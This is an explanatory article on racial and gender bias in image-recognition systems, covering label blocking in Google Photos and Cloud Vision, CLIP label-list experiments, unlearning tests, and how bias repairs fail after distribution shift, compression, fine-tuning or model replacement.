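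In 2020, Google restricted the label "gun" in Cloud Vision without blocking it entirely. Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, describes a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Cloud Vision labelled "gun". When the hand was given a salmon-coloured tint, the label changed to "monocular". Google apologised and adjusted its confidence scores, after which the service displayed "gun" only at high confidence.

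Developers can keep most of a label's function by requiring a higher score for it instead of blocking it. This works when mistakes score lower than most correct answers, but not when a picture of a person scores as high for "gorilla" as a picture of a gorilla does.

The "gun" label was less clearly a case of bias. Google said it had found objects wrongly labelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, who was researching such bias at Delft University of Technology, tested several images and thought the label might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. One pair of pictures can show that a tint changes the label, but not that the service makes more mistakes on one group than on another.

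### How the list of labels decides who is misclassified

Experiments with CLIP show the effect of the label list more clearly, because a developer can rewrite the list without changing the model. The figures below come from *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the same test on FairFace photographs, and several people worked on both papers, so the two are one piece of evidence.

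| Share of faces given | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-human label | 14.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A crime label | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |

Different groups fare worst in different rows. A tester who gave CLIP only the crime labels, such as "thief" and "suspicious person", might conclude that it was most unfair to white people.

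The rates in the two rows also depend on each other, because each face gets exactly one label. If a developer blocked the four non-human labels, the 14.4% of Black faces that had received them would get other labels instead. Some would get a correct label for race and sex and others might be labeled "criminal", so the share of Black faces with a crime label could be anywhere from 16.4% to 30.8%. Neither paper reports that experiment.

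Unlike blocking a bad label, adding a suitable one, as the researchers did with "child", gives the software a correct answer to choose. The new label helped young children, and it also roughly halved the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime or non-human label, from 29.5% to 14.7%. In the illustrative example, a new label that described the person well enough to score 3.4 would win with 37%, even with "gorilla" still on the list. But someone has to notice which people the existing labels describe badly, and adding "child" did very little for adults.

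Agarwal and colleagues also varied the threshold, using photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When CLIP returned only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the most likely labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Like blocking a word, the stricter threshold had hidden these associations without removing them from the scores.

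The results depend on the model as well as the label list. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on 400 million and 2.32 billion image-text pairs from the web, using the same labels for each, including "human being" and "criminal". With the larger dataset, the average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women's faces and from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men's. Accuracy on ImageNet also improved by 1.5%. A list that seems harmless with one model therefore needs testing again with the next.

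### Why word filters miss synonyms

A developer can review each label in a fixed list and decide whether to block it. Search in everyday language has no such list because users can type anything, so the usual safeguard is a filter that blocks queries containing certain words.

In a case from August 2026 that involved content rules rather than bias, such a filter missed a related term. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a Reddit user got no results in Google Photos for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although the user said cannabis was legal where they lived. A search for "hemp" brought up the pictures, and searches for "beer" and "cigarette" worked normally.

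The report rests largely on one user's experience, and Google had not commented when it appeared. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat a search of someone's own pictures like a request to a chatbot, but notes that this wouldn't explain why classic search also failed. The pictures still came up for other search terms.

This is expected if a search compares the query's embedding with those of the pictures, as CLIP does. "Hemp" and "cannabis" have similar meanings and therefore similar embeddings, so they retrieve many of the same pictures. A filter that compares only spelling treats the two words as unrelated. A filter on "gorilla" may likewise miss "silverback" or the word for gorilla in another language.

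The developer could filter by meaning instead and refuse any query whose embedding is close to that of "gorilla". This would catch more synonyms, but depending on the similarity threshold, it could also refuse "King Kong poster" or "zoo trip". Neither filter changes the results of permitted searches. If the encoder places a photograph of a person near pictures of apes, that photograph can still come up when someone searches for "animals".

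### Making a model forget a class

Machine unlearning goes further than a filter, since it is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The most reliable way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Because that takes a lot of computation, most methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by raising its loss on pictures of gorillas while keeping its loss on everything else low.

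A tester can't tell from the answers alone whether a model has lost the information it used to recognize gorillas. If a developer lowered the constant b for "gorilla" in the classification head by 1,000, the model would never give that label again. Its accuracy on gorillas would be 0%, but its encoder would be unchanged.

So a stricter test examines the embeddings:

1. Freeze the encoder of the model that has supposedly forgotten gorillas.
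2. Train a new head on its embeddings to separate gorillas from similar animals.
3. Do the same with a second model that never had gorillas in its training data.
4. Compare the two heads on new pictures.

The second model matters because an encoder can represent an animal absent from its training pictures, using what it learned about fur, faces and posture from pictures of chimpanzees and bears. In an invented example, if the new head gets 97% of pictures right with the first encoder and 90% with the second, only the extra 7 points suggest that the first model retains what it learned from pictures of gorillas. A linear head may also miss information that a small neural network can still find, as happened when researchers used LEACE to remove attributes from embeddings.

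Another test is to search for similar pictures. If a photograph of a gorilla brings up other gorillas, the encoder still groups them. Google had not claimed to have removed the class from Google Lens, and in 2023 a search with a gorilla photograph still brought up other gorillas, so the class was still there in some form, whatever changes Google had made.

Even unlearning gorillas perfectly would be the wrong fix for the mistake that Alciné found. The encoder did not separate some photographs of Black people from photographs of gorillas, and a model learns to separate them by training on both with correct labels. If the gorilla photographs are removed, the model can't learn that difference, and the person's photograph may then end up closest to "chimpanzee". Unlearning makes more sense for data that should never have been in the model, such as pictures that people did not agree to share,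 or for a category like "criminal" that no photograph can establish.

### When a block is reasonable

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need an app to label a gorilla, while a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. With billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will become known.

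Her last point explains why the block has been so hard to lift. To show with 95% confidence that the app makes this mistake on fewer than one in a billion photographs of people, Google would need to test about three billion of them and find no errors. A company that insists on that much evidence will probably never restore the label, however good its encoder becomes.

Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, objected that solving the problem matters beyond this one app. "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" he asked. Blocking a label lets a photo app avoid naming an animal, but it wouldn't help a car predict whether a shape at the roadside will step into the road.

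Ordóñez also speculated that Google and Apple might now be able to tell people from other primates, but keep the feature off because another mistake would damage their reputations. Marconi, the Google spokesman, said the company had improved its technology, partly with more diverse images. Because users can't try the feature, the block would hide any such improvement from them, as it once hid the fault.

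Mitchell's argument is convincing for a family photo app. A user who wants gorilla pictures from last summer can find them by the date of the zoo visit, and the harm the block prevents is grave. The same block would be absurd in software that sorts pictures from wildlife cameras, where finding apes may be the purpose and few pictures show people. Ordóñez's objection applies to what a company does after blocking the label, and to what it lets others believe about the model in the meantime.

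A block is therefore a reasonable way to limit harm while engineers work on the cause, provided that the company discloses both the lost function and the unrepaired fault. An empty results page hides the lost function because it suggests that the user has no such pictures. A short message that the app doesn't support searches for apes and monkeys would be more honest. The company should also tell developers who use the same encoder in other apps about the fault, because the block doesn't protect those apps.

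Engineers can keep calculating the score for a blocked label without displaying it. They can run the model on photographs of consenting people, count how often "gorilla" would have been the top label for each group, and check whether new training data lower that number. They could also agree in advance on a result that would justify restoring the label with a strict threshold. NDTV described the 2015 removal as temporary, but it was still in force eight years later.

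## Why a repair can fail after deployment

Photo apps, hospitals and police forces seldom keep using the same model on the same kind of pictures. They get new cameras and users, engineers shrink the model to fit a phone or train it further for another task, and eventually a larger model replaces it. Each of these changes can reopen an accuracy gap that a repair had closed.

### Equal error rates in a new population

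Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones in each of two groups, A and B. At a hospital where half of each group is ill, its accuracy is 80% for both. At another hospital, half of group A but only a tenth of group B is ill. Accuracy is still 80% for group A, but for group B it is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. The classifier still satisfies equalised odds, but its accuracy is now 8 percentage points lower for group B.

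Equalised odds can fail too if the pictures themselves change. Say 84% of ill patients in each group score above the threshold, with normally distributed scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. A new scanner that lowers every score by 0.5 cuts the share of ill patients found to 50% in group A but only to 69% in group B. The scanner affected everyone's scores equally, but group A's lay closer to the threshold. (The numbers in both examples are illustrative.)

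In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well fairness carries over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect one of four things, such as an enlarged heart or the absence of disease. They used standard training and five alternatives, including resampling, group DRO and adversarial methods, with groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease.

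The repairs worked well on the Boston images. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and an adversarial method called DANN could close that gap while keeping AUC similar.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. In the other eight, a model's fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to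 its fairness elsewhere.

A simple sum shows where a new gap comes from:

new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

On Stanford images, one model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly labeled ill women and ill men as healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On images from Boston, the difference grew to 3.2 points because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. A team would need to find out what was different about the women's images.

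Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model when only the Boston data are available. Picking the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best on average among the training methods. These results are some of the best evidence that a repair can keep working at a different hospital.

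I would not rely on the embeddings alone, though. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a frozen X-ray encoder and found that its early layers encoded race most weakly but gave the largest gaps between groups. They tested only on the Boston collection, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about other hospitals, but it shows that encoding race weakly doesn't guarantee a small gap.

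### When several things change at once

Many methods for adapting a system to new data assume that only one thing has changed. If a disease is more common at a new hospital, for example, an engineer can give images of it more weight in training. That is enough only if the disease looks the same there as in the training data and the patients are otherwise similar.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a skin disease model trained on 12,024 cases from two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

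To find out why, the researchers compared the patients, the diagnoses and the images in turn, each time weighting the cases to cancel out the differences they had already found. All three had changed. The Colombian patients were older, and even at the same age and sex they had a different mix of diseases, with less eczema and psoriasis. The images differed even among patients with the same disease, age and sex, so reweighting for the mix of diseases would not have removed those differences.

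A repair can even make the gap worse. Schrouff and colleagues showed this with intensive-care records rather than images, using a model that predicted which patients would stay more than three days. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points, both in the general units that had supplied the training data and in specialised heart units. When they adjusted the predictions to equalise the odds, the gap fell to 0.8 points in the general units but rose to 11.4 in the heart units. Before the repair, the model had served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively poorly in the general units but relatively well in the heart units, so a correction in their favour would have widened the gap in the heart units.

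Shortcuts also make it risky to move a model to a new setting. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) found that all six models tested were worse at recognising a collapsed lung in images without a chest tube. A model that did well on a ward of patients already treated with a tube could do much worse in an emergency department, where most patients don't have one yet.

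A team that takes a model to a new site therefore has to collect labelled images there and measure both kinds of error for each group, at the threshold it will use. Schrouff and colleagues suggest first running the model without letting it influence care, and continuing to monitor it afterwards. But according to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), only 27 of 78 studies in the field tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared groups of patients, and none tracked a bias repair in later use. *FairGen* (2026), a method for making synthetic medical images, stayed competitive in accuracy on three outside collections but did better on some fairness measures than on others. The paper does not present this as evidence about clinical use.

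### What compression does to each group

Phones and cameras often run a compressed version of a model. Pruning sets many of the model's numbers to zero so that the software can skip them. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, which limits it to 256 possible values with 8 bits or 16 with 4.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of the weights in a CelebA classifier for blond hair. Average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. They emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These are relative increases, and the rates themselves, calculated from the published figures, give a different impression.

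| | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hair labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |

The striking increase for men is half a percentage point. Blond women lost more than blond men, even though blond men are far rarer in the data. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The experiment therefore shows that the average can change little while one group loses 8 points, but it doesn't show that the rarest group always loses most.

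Later work suggests that much of the damage from pruning is avoidable. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) removed 90 to 95% of the weights from a model trained on CelebA without significantly increasing bias. They trained for longer and chose which weights to remove across the whole model instead of layer by layer. Training one model on all 40 attributes also produced less bias than training a separate model for each. Bias increased when they removed more than 95% of the weights, although average accuracy was still higher than before pruning.

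Quantisation can strengthen a shortcut because rounding erases fine detail first, while a background often remains recognisable. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, tested this on CLIP and similar models, using photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. They measured the drop in accuracy from usual to unusual surroundings, as a percentage of accuracy in usual ones. Simple quantisation increased this drop by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and 12.5 at 4 bits. A method that rotates the embeddings and other intermediate results before rounding them caused no significant change at 8 or 6 bits, but added 4 points at 4 bits. The test did not include groups of people, so it shows a mechanism but does not measure how large the effect on them would be.

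Engineers can also save computation by processing only part of each image. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, had CLIP drop half of each image's 256 patches. On average over eight datasets, five common methods of choosing which patches to keep changed worst-group accuracy by at most about 7% of its original value. A sixth, which keeps the patches most similar to a text such as "a photo of a bird", lowered it by 36.7%. On Waterbirds, those patches tended to show the background.

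Blanking out the background before dropping patches raised worst-group accuracy by 25.6% on Waterbirds but lowered it by 39.7% on MetaShifts, another test of background shortcuts. A team therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one dataset will work on its own data. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, likewise calls the effect of compression on bias an open question, with results that vary by method and group.

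Tests should use the version of the model that will run on the device. Testers can run the original and compressed models on the same images and compare false positives and false negatives for each group. If group labels are missing, they can look at the images on which the two models disagree. Hooker and colleagues found that rare attributes were overrepresented among these images, and that accuracy on them was only about 50%. The number of such images is also a rough measure of how much the model has changed. The label given by most models changed for about 400 images after 8-bit quantisation, compared with 5,057 after 95% pruning.

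### When further training brings a shortcut back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on images for a new task. If those images contain a shortcut, training to lower the average loss pushes the model to use it again, even if an earlier repair had stopped it from doing so.

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can make a repaired model more biased comes from language models. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) measured bias every 500 steps of fine-tuning and found that it increased on every task, in both repaired and unrepaired models. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) also found that fine-tuning on biased data usually left a repaired model more biased than before. Image models follow the same training principle, but I know of no equally direct test of a repaired image encoder.

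There is good evidence that image models can pass on shortcuts from their earlier training. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one model to tell men from women and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images for 11 new labels. For seven labels, starting from the model trained to tell men from women made no difference to bias. For the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, it increased the difference between men's and women's false positive rates. The effect disappeared with more images, at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

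They also cut the bias almost in half, while keeping the accuracy benefit of the earlier training, by changing the mix of men and women with a given label in the fine-tuning images. This is encouraging for small teams, who can choose a few thousand fine-tuning images but not the billions used to train an encoder. But it may not be enough for every model. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on labelled collections such as ImageNet-21k were more likely to keep their old biases regardless of the fine-tuning data. They also found that fine-tuning on larger datasets was more likely to add new biases.

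Fine-tuning can also make a post-hoc patch outdated, because engineers fitted the patch to the old embeddings. Suppose a projection removes the direction that separates men from women, and fine-tuning rotates that direction by 30 degrees. The old projection then leaves a component half as long as the new direction vector (the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5). Engineers therefore have to refit projections, classification heads and thresholds after fine-tuning, then repeat the group tests.

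### Replacing the model with a larger one

A larger model with more training data usually has higher average accuracy, but it can make different mistakes about people. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* to 14 CLIP-style models of several sizes, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. Each model classified 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts using eight labels: "human being", four non-human labels and three related to crime.

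The table shows how often two of the architectures chose "criminal". The larger has 428 million adjustable numbers and the smaller 151 million. The last column shows how the larger model's use of the correct label changed as the dataset grew.

| Group | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion | Change in "human being", larger model |
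|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% | +1 point |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% | +6 |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% | −2 |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% | +50 |
| Black women | 81% | 8% | 21% | 41% | −15 |
| Latina women | 16% | 1% | 4% | 39% | −41 |
| White women | 9% | 1% | 2% | 23% | −56 |
| Asian women | 11% | 0% | 0% | 7% | +11 |

More data made the smaller model choose "criminal" less often and the larger model choose it much more often. Birhane and colleagues stress the increase for Black and Latino men. But as "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men in the larger model, "suspicious person" fell by 65. The model had mostly switched from one accusatory label to another, and the share of Black men it labelled correctly hardly changed. Correct labels fell most for white and Latina women. A team that tracked only "criminal" would misjudge whom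 the new data had harmed.

The dataset's makers also loosened their filter, lowering the minimum similarity between image and text from 0.3 to 0.28, so the dataset's size may not be the only cause. Birhane and colleagues warn that wording the labels differently could easily reverse the results.

Newer evidence partly supports them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews research on bias in CLIP models and cites a finding that larger datasets can lead models to learn subtler human biases. The title of another study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), emphasizes which data a model learns from. Tan and colleagues found that model size alone is a poor guide to bias in models that answer questions about pictures. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model they tested had an accuracy gap of 21 points on CelebA but less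 than 2 on UTKFace.

Some later models were less likely to give faces a non-human label, the mistake that made Google Photos notorious. Almost none of the models in Birhane and colleagues' test did so. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the original CLIP test with new models and found a rate of at most 0.1% in any group, compared with 14.4% for Black faces in 2021. Even a rate of 0.1% would be far too high for an app with millions of users. Models from the same project, trained on images with blurred faces, also classified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women.

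After replacing an encoder, a team has to test the complete product, with its actual labels, question wording and thresholds, and not just the encoder. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that when developers attach different CLIP encoders to a language model and train the combination, the resulting representations become similar, which weakens the link between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished system. The team also has to refit any projection and choose new thresholds, because the old directions and score scale may not apply to the new model. It has to retest any blocked label to see whether the block is still needed and which label the new model gives instead.
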